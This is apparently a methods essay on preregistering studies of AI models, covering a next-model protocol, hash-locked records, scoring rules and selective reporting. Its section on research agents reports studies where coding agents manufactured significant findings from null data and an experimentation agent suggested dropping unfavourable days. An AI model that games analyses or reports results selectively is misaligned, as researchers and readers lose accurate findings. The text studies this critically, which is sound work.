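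In one study, six doctoral students used the forms while working on a task to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers. Several treated the first form as a list of things they might try and had to be reminded to commit. One wanted to register two versions of the problem, and others named a metric without saying how they would average it. One student registered a method for filling in missing answers and later decided that another was better, but kept to the plan. When asked what they would do about a disappointing test result, three of the six described steps that involved going back to the test data.

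Five of the six students saw benefits in the forms. The study was small and had no comparison group, so it can't show that the forms improve research, but it shows that intelligent people write vague commitments unless prompted for specifics.

### A registered prediction for Principled Consistency

The entry below is an example of what a researcher could register for Sonnet's type. The comparison model is Qwen, which also has high DD but showed almost no gap.

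| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Principled Consistency models score higher on the Dissociation Index with a reasoned norm than with a virtue instruction. |
| Test model | The first eligible model released after registration, recorded by its full version identifier. |
| Comparison model | Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct, from the published weights. |
| Assigning the type | 60 control runs in each language. The test model must average at least 25 on DD, 0.375 on VCAD and 90 on ORI in both languages. If it doesn't, the prediction remains untested and the next eligible model takes its place. |
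| Prompts | Fukui's control, reasoned and virtue instructions, safety prompt and facilitator script in Japanese and English, attached word for word. |
| Settings | Ten agents, temperature 0.9, at most 2,000 tokens per turn, provider's defaults otherwise. |
| Runs | 150 per instruction, language and model, with no early stopping. |
| Refusals and errors | A refused turn stays in the data as it is. After a technical error, retry three times, then replace the whole run. If the test model refuses more than 20% of turns, the result is inconclusive. |
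| Scoring | Fukui's keyword lists and scripts, attached. The *z*-scores use the averages and standard deviations of Fukui's original runs. No judge model. |
| Measure | The gap, meaning the average index with the reasoned norm minus the average with the virtue instruction. |
| Supported | In both languages, the 90% interval for the test model's gap is entirely above 0.7, its share of monologue is higher with the reasoned norm (90% interval above zero), and the interval for Qwen's gap is entirely below 0.7. |
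| Failed | In either language, the interval for the test model's gap is entirely below 0.7, its share of monologue is lower with the reasoned norm (90% interval below zero), or the interval for Qwen's gap is entirely above 0.7. |
| Inconclusive | Any other result. |
| Pilot history | Fukui's published results suggested the claim and the cut-offs. No pilot runs. |

The minimum of 0.7 is based on Fukui's reading of GPT-4o mini's results. That model's averages varied by about 0.7 across instructions and languages, and Fukui saw no systematic effect. The minimum is also half of Sonnet's gap. By the earlier estimate, a gap above 0.7 would occur by chance about one time in four, and only one of Fukui's four models had a gap that large.

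Sonnet's index had a standard deviation of about 2 within each condition. If that holds for the test model and its true gap is 1.4, 150 runs per condition give about a 92% chance in each language that the interval will lie entirely above 0.7. If there is no gap, the interval has the same chance of lying entirely below 0.7. With Fukui's 15 runs per condition, both chances would be about 25%, and most results would be inconclusive.

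The VCAD cut-off is the weakest part of the entry because Qwen and Sonnet score close together in English. An average of 60 runs has a standard error of 0.014 to 0.019, so a model whose true score is close to 0.375 could average above or below the cut-off. The researcher should therefore report how far the model's average was from the cut-off.

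## Fixing the record before the results can be known

A registered prediction means little if readers can't tell it was made before the results were known. Researchers who study AI models record their predictions in a public registry, in a locked file in a public code repository, or in a document of their own. Outsiders can check some of these records much more fully than others.

### What each kind of record proves

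OSF and AsPredicted timestamp each plan and keep a copy that the researcher can't edit, so a reader can be confident that the plan existed on that date with that wording. The registries don't check whether the plan is sound or whether the researcher followed it.

Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, used a code repository instead. Zhang tested whether models can work out the rules of unfamiliar worlds, such as one where force is proportional to speed. For each world, Zhang wrote the predictions, prompts and pass criteria into one file and computed its SHA-256 hash, a 64-character string that changes completely if a single character of the file changes. Zhang put the hash in the file's header and tagged that version in git, which tracks changes to files. Whenever someone saves a new version, a script recomputes the hash and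 rejects the change if the result doesn't match the hash in the header.

This catches careless edits, but a dishonest owner could change the file, compute a new hash and move the tag. Git also takes its dates from the user's computer, and the user can set them to any day. The paper prints the hashes, so readers can detect any change made to the files after it was published, but the results already existed by then. Nothing suggests that Zhang tampered with the files, but a reader who wanted to rule it out would need a copy that someone else had kept.

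The headline results for two of the three worlds were preregistered but come from a second attempt. Zhang ran a first round, added a paragraph to the prompt asking for the smallest possible set of rules with links between them, locked the new version and ran the study again. The new paragraph raised the pass rate in both worlds, to 6 of 15 each. Zhang states which locked version each result comes from and calls preregistration "a floor and not a ceiling", partly because locked criteria can't make the models that judge the answers reliable. When two judges disagreed, human auditors sided with one of them in 14 of 17 cases in one world, but with that same judge in only 2 of 12 in another.

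Tian (2026) kept a similar record for *Contagious Fingerprints*, a study of whether a model that takes over another model's conversation picks up the first model's style. Before generating the data for each confirmatory stage, Tian saved the hypotheses, thresholds and exclusion rules in a configuration file. The paper lists the predictions that failed as well as those that succeeded.

When predictions are recorded in an internal document, such as the roadmap that held Fukui's 12, outsiders have to take the researcher's word for what it said and when. A researcher who wants to keep a plan private can post its hash on a registry. The hash doesn't reveal the plan, but once the researcher publishes the file, anyone can confirm that it hasn't changed since the hash was posted.

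| Record | Who sets the date | Can the owner change it unnoticed? | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public registry entry | The registry | No | The plan existed on that date |
| Locked file in a public repository | The researcher's computer | Yes, unless someone else kept a copy | The file matches its published hash |
| Internal document | The researcher | Yes | The researcher says that the plan existed |
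| Internal document with its hash on a registry | The registry | No | The plan existed on that date, once the researcher publishes it |

### When the model already exists

If a model is already public, even the best of these records can't rule out that researchers saw results before registering. The Psychonomic Society's *Preregistration of a forking path* describes the main advantage of preregistration as showing "without doubt" that researchers didn't choose their hypotheses and analysis in response to the data. That is roughly true of a psychology experiment, because nobody can see the participants' answers before recruiting them. But a researcher with access to a released model can run a study, read the results, register the study and then run it again. The registration would be genuine, and the final data would be newer than the plan.

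Wednesday's run is still useful, because if Monday's result came from luck in the sampling of replies, it will probably disappear. But if the researcher tried twenty prompts and kept the one that happened to push this model in the desired direction, the same prompt will push it that way again. A pilot history would reveal the search only if the researcher reported it honestly, and the statement in Vaccaro's template that data collection hasn't begun also depends on the researcher's honesty.

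### Research agents that search for results

Such a search now takes people little time. Researchers increasingly let coding agents, which are language models that can write and run analysis code, choose the analysis. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four frontier agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time, compared with 5% for a single test chosen in advance. A person who ran several independent tests and reported any significant result would need about 15 tests to reach the lower rate and 76 to reach the higher one.

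The request more or less invites a search, but people make similar requests at work. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps staff run commercial experiments. One user asked whether a treatment's effect was significant in any seven-day period. In some sessions, the agent recommended tricks such as removing readings from unfavourable days.

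Readers would have trouble spotting selective reporting afterwards. According to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a typical pipeline doesn't record the comparisons an agent discarded. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents different personas but the same data and question, and the agents often reached opposite conclusions that suited their personas. Even so, 86% of the agents' reports passed review by an AI, and 78% passed review by a majority of human experts.

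Agents don't always behave this way. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reviewed agents' code and raw model calls in two case studies and found no sign that they had hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents started with more marketable claims but dropped them in favour of negative results, although 7 of 11 people had expected p-hacking or cherry-picking. Two cases are limited evidence, and agents' behaviour seems to vary by model and task. In Gunsilius and colleagues' reanalyses of published data, Claude Sonnet 5.5 kept choosing the same specification on one dataset. On another, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search, but it still chose an analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant.

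Researchers can reset an agent and run it again, which they can't do with a colleague. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to correct the agent's p-value:

1. Keep the code for the analysis that the agent chose, and its p-value, *p*.
2. Run that code on many subsamples of the data, and mark as favourable those with a p-value of *p* or less.
3. Reset the agent, give it the subsamples with the original prompt, and record how often it chooses the same analysis.
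4. Divide how often it does so on favourable subsamples by how often it does so overall. Call the result λ.

By Bayes' rule, the corrected p-value is λ*p*. When there is no effect, a valid test gives a p-value of *p* or less with probability *p*. If the agent is λ times as likely to choose the analysis in those cases, the probability of a p-value that low among the analyses it chooses is λ*p*. If λ is 2, a reported p-value of 0.03 becomes 0.06. In simulations, the correction brought the false positive rate down to nearly 5%.

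The method assumes that the researcher fixed the prompt without looking at the data. It can't correct for a researcher who rewrites the prompt after reading the agent's first answer, so the prompt still needs a dated record.

### The next-model protocol

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah deal with the problem of the existing model in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*. They propose that researchers register a study for a model that hasn't come out yet:

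1. Finish the prompts, settings and analysis on current models, with as much trial and error as necessary.
2. Register the whole procedure, along with the future models that will be eligible and a rule for choosing among them.
3. Wait for the first eligible model.
4. Run the registered analysis on that model and report the result.

The researcher can truthfully tell the registry that no data exist. It is harder to define eligibility precisely enough that a stranger could decide whether a new release qualifies. Thomas and colleagues recommend naming the model families and setting limits on measures such as price, benchmark scores and the share of invalid replies. A plan should also cover what happens if a developer launches a new family. Otherwise, a researcher who dislikes the first result could declare the model ineligible.

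The protocol assumes that the researcher has no early access to the model. Employees of the developer and outside testers often have it, so they should disclose this or choose another company's model.

### How well the protocol worked

Thomas and colleagues tested the protocol on two tasks where they knew the right answer. In one, models classified 100 peer reviews from 2020 as written by a human or an AI. Public language models weren't widely available then, so none of the reviews should be AI-written. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. No one had tried to change these people's diets, and the second day had fewer calories about half the time.

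They ran both tasks on 20 models with 11 configurations, which varied the prompt, the sampling settings and whether the model saw items one at a time or in batches of ten. They counted a result as false when a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI or chose the second day in at least 53% of the pairs. Then they checked whether the same configuration also gave a false result on the next model released.

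| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| False results | 23 | 44 |
| Did not carry over to the next model | 17 (73.9%) | 32 (72.7%) |
| 95% interval | 53.5% to 87.5% | 58.2% to 83.7% |
| Carried over | 26% | 27% |
| False results as a share of all valid results | 12% | 24% |

The intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat results from the same model as independent.

The last two rows help explain why the protocol worked. In the food diary task, a configuration that had just produced a false result did so again 27% of the time, hardly more than the 24% for all configurations. Most of these false results were probably noise or quirks of one model. The threshold was also low, since a model choosing at random would pick the second day in at least 53 of 100 pairs about 31% of the time. In the review task, false results recurred at about twice the overall rate, and four of the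 six that recurred came from prompts that presented ten reviews at once. The protocol can't expose a bias that the old and new models share.

Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol. They registered it on 25 March 2026, six days before the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out. Seven configurations had given false results on GPT-5.4, the last model released before the registration, and six of the seven did not on Grok 4.20. With so few cases, the 95% interval for that share runs from about 49% to 97%. GPT-5.4 wasn't on the registration's list of pilot models, but starting from the newest model on the list, GPT-5.3 Chat, hardly changes the conclusion, since none of its five false results would have carried over.

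A strategic researcher could register the configuration with the most extreme result on the latest model, or the one that had worked most often so far. Under either strategy, at least 60% of the false results still failed to carry over. When researchers used only one developer's models, at least 50% failed to carry over, though some of these comparisons had very few cases.

Thomas and colleagues also checked whether real effects survived, because a test that rejected everything would block false results too. They resampled the food diaries so that the second day really was lower in 55% to 95% of pairs. When one model detected the effect, the next model detected it about as often as the first model did on a fresh resample. The confidence intervals overlapped at every effect size. Any loss of power from the protocol was too small to show up here, though that doesn't prove there is none.

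Someone who registered on a random day between 7 August 2025 and 27 May 2026 would have waited an average of 14.5 days (median 10.3) for the next model. The longest gap, over the winter holidays, was seven weeks. Waiting for a newer model without registering would not have been enough, because four of the six models released after the registration still gave a false result with at least one configuration.

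### What one release adds to a typology

In these tasks the models were measuring instruments. Humans wrote the reviews, so any AI label was an error, whichever model gave it. A typology describes the models themselves, so if the next Principled Consistency model doesn't respond to reasons and virtue language as Sonnet did, Fukui's finding may have been false, or it may be true only of Sonnet. The researcher can find out which by also repeating the registered test on Sonnet.

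Each new model adds only one case, however many times the researcher runs it. Even a strikingly successful prediction would not show whether the type exists or two models happen to be alike. Models in this study were released about every 15 days. At that pace, if a quarter of new models belonged to the type, collecting five members would take around ten months. Those five might not be independent cases either, since some could come from the same developer, and the six models released after the registration came from four developers.

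The researcher should register the number of releases in advance, because anyone who can stop at any point will be tempted to stop after a success.

### Objections to preregistration

Horton and colleagues argue that preregistration is pointless when experiments are cheap. That argument is weaker against the next-model protocol, because nobody can run experiments on a model that doesn't exist yet. Vaccaro adds that reanalysing published studies is also almost free, yet researchers widely endorse registries for meta-analyses because the choice of studies and outcomes is so flexible.

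Researchers can still game preregistration. Suppose a researcher privately registers ten tuned configurations for the next model, and each has a 27% chance of working again. If the chances are independent, at least one will work 96% of the time, and the researcher can publish only a successful one. Thomas and colleagues reply that AsPredicted flags and blocks near-duplicate entries and that OSF makes registrations public after an embargo. A determined researcher could probably get around both safeguards by using several accounts. But that would be deliberate fraud, whereas ordinary p-hacking can result from wishful thinking alone.

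Machine learning researchers often say that open code is enough, because anyone can easily rerun an experiment. Vaccaro replies that published code reproduces the final version but leaves out the prompts and models that the researcher tried and dropped. Reviewers could test alternatives themselves, but few have the time. Vaccaro's reply seems right for existing models. For later models, though, complete code with a public date and a decision rule does much of what a registration would do, because any reader can run it on the next release and the original researcher can no longer adjust it.

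In *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*, Szollosi and colleagues raise the most serious objection, which is about theory. They argue that a statistical test is informative only to the extent that the statistical model matches the theory behind it, so fixing the test in advance won't help if the match is poor. They also see little reason to expect that preregistering will lead researchers to better theories.

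If Fukui's Deliberation Depth doesn't measure deliberation, a registered prediction based on it could succeed on ten new models without showing how they deliberate. *Why preregistration is not redundant* (2019) accepts that registration can't supply better theories and defends it as harm reduction. This defence is modest but good, because a weak theory is worse when researchers can also choose their analysis freely.

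Rubin (2024) objects on different grounds in *Preregistration Does Not Improve the Transparent Evaluation of Severity*. The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a test severe if it would probably not have confirmed the hypothesis had the hypothesis been false. A pregnancy test that requires five positive results is more severe than one that requires a single positive, regardless of when the researcher chose that requirement. The earlier paper *Does preregistration improve the credibility of research findings?* (2020) concludes from this that readers can judge severity from a full account of the current methods and data, without knowing what the researcher planned.

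That's true in principle, and more so for AI experiments than for most, because a reader could run all 2,430 versions of Vaccaro's anchoring study and see how many give the same result. But readers usually have only the versions the researcher chose to publish.

Rubin grants that registration may help readers judge severity in Mayo's sense, but not if researchers can depart from the plan. Defenders usually allow departures. *Don’t Interfere with my Art*, a reply to critics in psychology, says that a registration isn't a law and that researchers need only be honest about what they changed. But disclosing a change doesn't restore the error rate of the original test. Starting again is often impractical for psychologists, but someone studying AI models can register the revised plan and wait another ten days or so for the next release.

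The same reply describes blinding, which helps when the data already exist. A colleague shuffles the outcome, and the researcher chooses an analysis using the shuffled data before applying it to the real data. In an AI study, the colleague could scramble the labels of the instruction formats. Hiding the models' names would work less well, because many models have a recognisable style.

### The Protzko retraction

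Advocates of preregistration have also made false claims about their own preregistrations. Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues (2023), in *High replicability of newly-discovered social-behavioral findings is achievable*, reported on 16 new findings that four laboratories had tested and then tried to replicate. The team included Leif Nelson, a co-author of *False-Positive Psychology*, and Brian Nosek, who directs the Center for Open Science, the organisation behind OSF. The Center's *The reforms are working* presented the high replication rate as evidence that practices such as preregistration and large samples are associated with replicable findings.

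*Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper on 24 September 2024. Bak-Coleman and Devezer had pointed out in *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour* that replicability wasn't the project's original outcome and that the team hadn't preregistered the replicability analyses, although they said in the paper that they had. The retraction notice confirmed the lack of preregistration and stated that the authors had selected outcome measures and analyses "with knowledge of the data". Hill (2024) reports in *Science paper about importance of scientific rigor retracted* that the authors said they were "embarrassed by our elementary errors".

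In *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, Jessica (2024) describes reviewing the paper for the journal's investigation. According to the paper, the pilot studies had also been preregistered, but a search found only a handful of the registrations. Before publication, reviewers had asked for more detail about the pilots.

The retraction shows that a paper's claim to be preregistered needs checking, even when its authors are experts on the subject. The critics could check this one because the project's files were on OSF. The retraction doesn't show that preregistration fails to improve research, since the study couldn't have settled that question either way.

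## Scoring predictions and reporting the ones that failed

Researchers usually score their own predictions after seeing the results. If the predictions use words such as "high" or "minimal", researchers can count almost any result as a success. Writing down the scoring rule with the predictions, before anyone can know the results, removes most of that freedom.

### Choosing the verdicts

A scoring rule needs at least three verdicts, because a result can fail to support a prediction without showing that the prediction was wrong. *EvalRx* (2026), a paper on a system for finding and repairing faults in AI models, counts a hypothesis as supported only if the test follows its protocol and the effect runs in the predicted direction, reaches a minimum size declared in advance, and survives a correction for multiple tests. It counts a hypothesis as refuted if the evidence contradicts it and as inconclusive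 otherwise.

People can disagree about when evidence contradicts a prediction. One of the studies in *What Does a Harness Repair?* avoids this by comparing the whole confidence interval with a fixed margin of 5 percentage points. A similar rule would work for a prediction that some gap will exceed 0.7:

| Interval for the gap | Verdict |
|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.8 | Supported |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | Right direction, but too small |
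| −0.3 to 0.4 | Too small, direction unclear |
| −0.9 to −0.2 | Reversed |
| −0.2 to 1.1 | Inconclusive |

Researchers tend to use "reversed" too freely. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026), a study of how small models repair their own code, calls a claim reversed based on an effect of −3 with a *p*-value of 0.78. That result is inconclusive, as are the four that Fukui calls reversed.

A separate verdict for effects that are too small keeps near misses from being counted as successes. *LawKAN* (2026), a study of neural network layers with mathematical laws built into them, has 130 predictions from an internal log. Of these, 83 met their thresholds, 29 failed, and some of the other 18 went in the predicted direction but fell short of their thresholds. The count of 83 is a little generous because it includes cases where an alternative outcome named in advance occurred instead. *Calibrating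 the Checksum* (2026), on detecting hardware errors in matrix calculations, is stricter. Two of five predictions in one set missed their ranges, one by only two percentage points, and the researchers reported both as misses.

Some predictions turn out to be impossible to score. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), which examines the rules that language models keep or lose during training, puts these in a separate category and never counts them as passes or failures.

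The rule must also cover how to combine several results. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026) tested how 60 models respond when a user pushes them, and predicted typical behaviours for the models of four developers. A developer's profile passed if most of its testable behaviours showed the predicted difference, and very rare behaviours didn't count as testable. Google's profile passed on a single behaviour (*p* = 0.043) because its other one was too rare. The researchers had fixed this rule in advance, but it was still lenient.

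### Chance rates and related predictions

Adding the chance rates of a set of predictions gives the number that someone guessing blindly would get right on average. Multiplying them gives the chance that the guesser would get them all right, but only if the predictions are independent.

In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) looked for signs that a language model internally represents a path it doesn't take. In one experiment, a decoder had to pick the right option out of two in each of two matched worlds, and the right option switched between them. Blind guessing can get both right as often as half the time, because a decoder whose guesses also tend to switch will usually get both right or both wrong. The original threshold of 25% treated the two guesses as independent. Sion discovered the error by simulating guesses and dropped the threshold before collecting data for the experiment.

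Fukui predicted that GPT-4o mini would have the lowest Deliberation Depth (DD) score, Llama a low one and Qwen a high one. If "low" means the bottom half of the four models and "high" means the top half, the third prediction must be right whenever the first two are. The chance of all three being right under a random ranking is therefore 1/4 × 1/3, or 1/12. Treating them as independent would give 1/4 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/16.

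Predictions can also exclude each other. Fukui predicted that Llama would have the highest score for consistency (VCAD) and also that Qwen would. This raised the chance that one prediction would be right, but at least one had to fail, so at most eight of the nine predictions about levels could succeed.

Chance is often too weak a baseline for judging a prediction. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked language models to predict their own behaviour, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user objected. When the models saw the exact test questions, their predictions correlated with their behaviour at 0.24. Their answers to the same question about AI agents in general correlated with it at 0.28, and the average behaviour of the other models at 0.53. Without these comparisons, the 0.24 would look like modest self-knowledge. A prediction that beats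 chance may reflect only general knowledge, so researchers should compare it with what someone could have predicted without the theory.

### Scoring Fukui's 12 predictions

Fukui counts eight of the 12 predictions as supported and four as unsupported, but the published list has no scoring rule. The last column below applies a rule in which "high" and "low" mean the top and bottom half of the four models, and a difference between models counts only if it is at least twice its standard error in both languages. This rule is also post hoc, so the new verdicts mainly show how much the verdicts depend on the choice of rule.

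| Prediction | Result (Japanese / English) | Chance rate | Fukui's verdict | Verdict under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini has the lowest DD | 7.9 / 4.0; Llama 9.4 / 9.2 | 1/4 | Supported | Inconclusive in Japanese, supported in English |
| GPT-4o mini has the lowest VCAD | 0.235 / 0.300; Qwen 0.265 / 0.365 | 1/4 | Supported | Inconclusive in Japanese, supported in English |
| GPT-4o mini has low ORI | 54.0 / 54.0 | 1/2 | Supported | Supported |
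| Llama has low DD | 9.4 / 9.2 | 1/2 | Supported | Supported |
| Llama has the highest VCAD | 0.411 / 0.386; Sonnet 0.384 / 0.398 | 1/4 | Supported | Inconclusive |
| Llama has low ORI in Japanese | 9.6 | 1/2 | Supported | Supported |
| Qwen has high DD | 40.2 / 39.2 | 1/2 | Supported | Supported |
| Sonnet has the highest ORI | 285.7 / 265.3; Qwen 114.9 / 122.6 | 1/4 | Supported | Supported |
| Qwen has the highest VCAD | 0.265 / 0.365 | 1/4 | Not supported | Reversed in Japanese, inconclusive in English |
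| Sonnet's Dissociation Index varies little under the virtue instruction | 0.28 / 0.42 standard deviations below control | No margin given | Not supported | Inconclusive |
| Echoing the instruction predicts DD, VCAD and ORI | Correlations of −0.161, 0.256 and 0.056 | No cut-off given | Not supported | Inconclusive |
| Heavy echoing causes interference | No measure given | Unknown | Not supported | Impossible to score |

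The clearest mistake is "Llama has the highest VCAD". Llama came first in Japanese, but Sonnet did in English, and neither difference is large compared with the noise. Based on the published averages, it would be fair to score the claim as true in Japanese and false in English, or, more strictly, as inconclusive.

Five of the eight successes still pass in full under the stricter rule, but four of those five had an even chance of coming true anyway. If the published standard deviations describe individual agents instead of whole runs, the differences could be up to about three times as large relative to the noise, and both predictions about GPT-4o mini's lowest scores would probably pass. The prediction about Llama's consistency would still fail in English.

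Three of the four unsupported predictions are better described as untested. Fukui expected the virtue instruction to make little difference to Sonnet's Dissociation Index, and counted the prediction as failed because that instruction produced Sonnet's lowest scores. But with 15 runs per condition, the 90% intervals for the difference from the control condition run from about −0.9 to 0.3 standard deviations in Japanese and −1.0 to 0.2 in English. Both intervals include no change and a large drop.

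### What the eight successes show

The predictions did much better than chance. Guessing would get about three of the eight supported predictions right, since four had a 1/4 chance of being right and four had a 1/2 chance. If each metric ranked the four models at random, the chance of eight of the nine predictions about levels coming true would be 1 in 864. Even if DD and ORI always ranked the models in the same order, the chance would be 1 in 144.

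But Fukui had grounds for the predictions. In the earlier simulations, GPT-4o mini had written the fewest monologues of the three models and Qwen the most. DD counts words in monologues as well as in speech, so anyone who expected DD to follow the same order would have made the same three predictions.

The larger problem is that the predictions overlap with the definitions of the types. The three about GPT-4o mini restate the definition of Output Filter, and the three about Llama restate the definition of Defensive Repetition. Their success shows that Fukui knew roughly how these models would score, but it isn't separate evidence for the types, just as correctly predicting four people's heights wouldn't show that people come in four kinds.

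The failed prediction about levels didn't count against the typology either. Fukui had expected Qwen to be the most consistent model, and when it wasn't, a middling VCAD became part of the definition of Critical Internalization. Because the typology could be so easily adjusted to fit a failed prediction, the successful predictions give it little support.

The three predictions about relations were a better test. None succeeded, but two still influenced the conclusions. Sonnet's unexpected sensitivity to the instruction format became part of the study's central finding, and the weak correlations with echoing became evidence that compliance and ethical processing are largely separate. Both are reasonable hypotheses for a new study, but inconclusive results can't establish them.

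### Twelve ranges that all missed

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, made 12 predictions that could fail much more easily. They concerned function vectors, which researchers extract from a model's internal activity while it works through examples of a task. Adding the vector back later can make the model do the task without any examples. Before running any models, Nadaf predicted the method's accuracy range on each task. The results are averages over six models.

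| Task | Predicted accuracy | Result | Nadaf's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.45–0.60 | 0.813 | Falsified |
| Synonyms | 0.20–0.40 | 0.434 | Partially confirmed |
| Categories of things | 0.25–0.45 | 0.508 | Partially confirmed |
| Capital cities | 0.40–0.65 | 0.667 | Partially confirmed |
| English to Spanish | 0.25–0.50 | 0.856 | Falsified |
| Colours of objects | 0.30–0.55 | 0.573 | Partially confirmed |
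| Past tense | 0.35–0.55 | 0.914 | Falsified |
| Plurals | 0.30–0.50 | 0.958 | Falsified |
| Capital letters | 0.00–0.05 | 0.473 | Falsified |
| First letter | 0.05–0.20 | 0.632 | Falsified |
| Reversed words | 0.00–0.08 | 0.126 | Partially confirmed |
| Opposite sentiment | 0.00–0.05 | 0.112 | Partially confirmed |

Every result was above its predicted range. Six are marked "partially confirmed", which overstates how well those predictions did, especially for opposite sentiment, where the accuracy was more than twice the top of the range. If accuracies were equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, about two of the 12 would have landed in their ranges by chance.

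Nadaf still had a fairly good idea of which tasks would be easier. The midpoints of the predicted ranges differ for 64 pairs of tasks, and in 50 of them the task with the higher midpoint also had the higher accuracy. If Nadaf had predicted only which task in each pair would have the higher accuracy, 78% of the predictions would have been correct instead of none. Fukui's eight successful predictions were of this easier, directional kind.

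One mistaken assumption about how well function vectors work could explain all 12 misses, so they shouldn't be counted as 12 independent errors. The measurement method may also have contributed. Nadaf reports each vector's accuracy at its best layer and strength, and the best of many settings tends to look better than a typical one.

After these failures, Nadaf decided to keep a task in a model's later causal analyses only if the function vector worked more than 10% of the time on that model. The rule is reasonable, since there is little point in tracing how a vector works where it doesn't, but any result that depends on it is exploratory. Two tasks averaged only slightly above 10%, so a different threshold would probably have changed which cases remained.

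Nadaf also admits in the abstract that the study's main hypothesis was wrong, which few authors do. The hypothesis concerned the logit lens, a way of reading a model's likely answer from its intermediate layers. According to the abstract, Nadaf expected the lens to fail wherever function vectors failed, but in the introduction the prediction is that it would succeed in some of those cases. Few of the 72 cases supported either version (1 and 3, respectively), and readers can't tell which version came first. Copying each prediction word for word from the dated record would prevent this confusion.

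A researcher whose prediction fails may notice an unexpected effect and want to test it next. *Falsification, Not Exposure* sensibly allowed only one new registered test of each surprising effect, using newly generated outputs and excluding the data that had suggested it.

### Why success rates are hard to compare

Other studies from 2026 have very different records:

| Study | Outcome | Source of the predictions |
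|---|---|---|
| Nadaf | 0 of 12 within range | Expectations before any runs |
| Huang and colleagues | 2 of 10 supported, 6 falsified, 1 partly supported, 1 deferred | Internal list with no outside timestamp |
| Fukui | 8 of 12 supported | Private list made after the metrics were defined |
| Blandfort and Pawar | 9 of 13 replicated | Patterns in development data |
| Wang and Song | 29 of 30 confirmed | Patterns in 30% of the cases |

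Success rates are a poor way to rank researchers because some predictions are safer than others. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 49 models give emotional support. Only two of its ten hypotheses succeeded, but 13 of its 16 other predictions, about whether the scoring guide would rank artificial test cases in the expected order, came true. A high success rate was to be expected on those 16, since a scoring guide that failed most such checks would be useless, while the ten hypotheses were about things the researchers didn't yet know.

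Blandfort and Pawar, and Wang and Song (2026) in *When the Text Is Silent*, looked for patterns in one part of their data, fixed their predictions and then tested them on the rest. This is a sound way to rule out flukes, and four of Blandfort and Pawar's 13 patterns didn't replicate. But because both teams had already seen very similar data, their predictions should succeed more often than predictions made from theory alone.

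Wang and Song asked whether models that label texts add facts they remember about famous people. They explored the question with 300 public figures and tested their predictions on 695 others. Their 29 successes include ten predictions that Claude Sonnet 5.5 would show no effect. They counted these as confirmed when the results weren't significant. They list only one prediction of an effect for Gemini 3.8 Flash, so the other nine predictions for that model were probably of no effect. That would leave 11 predictions of an effect, ten of which succeeded.

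Three of those ten depend on the same measurement. GPT-5.6 Luna gave a remembered occupation 16.3 percentage points more often for famous names than for invented ones. Two safeguards each reduced this difference to zero, so each counted as a drop of 16.3 points. Either safeguard could have failed, but if the original difference was inflated by chance, all three estimates were too.

The held-out cases also tested new people with the same three models, so the results provide good evidence about how these models treat other famous names but little evidence about how the next model will.

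Readers can learn more from a list of predictions with their chance rates than from the overall percentage correct, because anyone can score 100% by predicting only what is obvious.

### Registered hypotheses that go missing

Even a careful score is misleading if some of the predictions go unreported. *Selective Hypothesis Reporting in Psychology* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) compared 459 preregistrations with the articles that followed. In 52% of the studies, the article left out at least one registered hypothesis. Replications had this kind of problem less often than original studies, perhaps because the original paper makes it obvious what to report.

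Not every omission is harmful. *Does preregistration improve the credibility of research findings?* gives the example of a woman who takes a pregnancy test and a drug test and reports only the first. Her silence about the drug test doesn't affect the claim that she is pregnant. The omission would matter if she took 100 pregnancy tests and reported only the one that came back positive. By this standard, Fukui could have left out a prediction about running costs, but not the one about Qwen's consistency, because it bears directly on the typology. *Does preregistration improve the credibility of research findings?* also argues that readers can detect biased omissions without a preregistration. That seems optimistic, since van den Akker and colleagues could find the missing hypotheses only by looking at the registrations.

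Journals add to the problem by preferring positive results. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, looked at the first hypothesis in each of 152 ordinary psychology articles and 71 registered reports, which journals accept before the results exist. The hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the registered reports.

The 96% success rate is hard to explain without selective reporting or flexible analysis. Even if every hypothesis in psychology were true, studies with 90% power would detect the predicted effect only 90% of the time. *Psychology needs to get tired of winning* (Haeffel, 2022) calls the field's record an "extraordinary winning streak". Part of the gap with registered reports may arise because researchers choose that format for hypotheses they are less sure of.

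Preregistration without a journal's advance commitment to publish may not change much. *Preregistration in practice* compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar ones that weren't preregistered, and did not find a lower share of positive results or smaller effects in the preregistered studies.

Reporting these findings counts in Fukui's favour. If the four unsupported predictions had been left out, the paper would have shown eight of eight predictions supported, and readers could not have known that all the predictions about relations had failed.

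### A reporting table

Failed predictions belong next to the claims they affect, including in the abstract. Wang and Song's only unconfirmed prediction was that GPT-5.6 Luna would rate job applicants with famous names as better leaders. The effect was 0.363 points in the exploratory data but 0.152 in the held-out data, and was not significant after correction (*p* = 0.14). They report this clearly in the results, but in the abstract they present an increase of 0.22 points, from both sets of data combined, as a finding. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), a study of how different AI models represent the same things, has a better rule, which is to report both the outcome of the test and the size of the trend when a clear trend misses its threshold.

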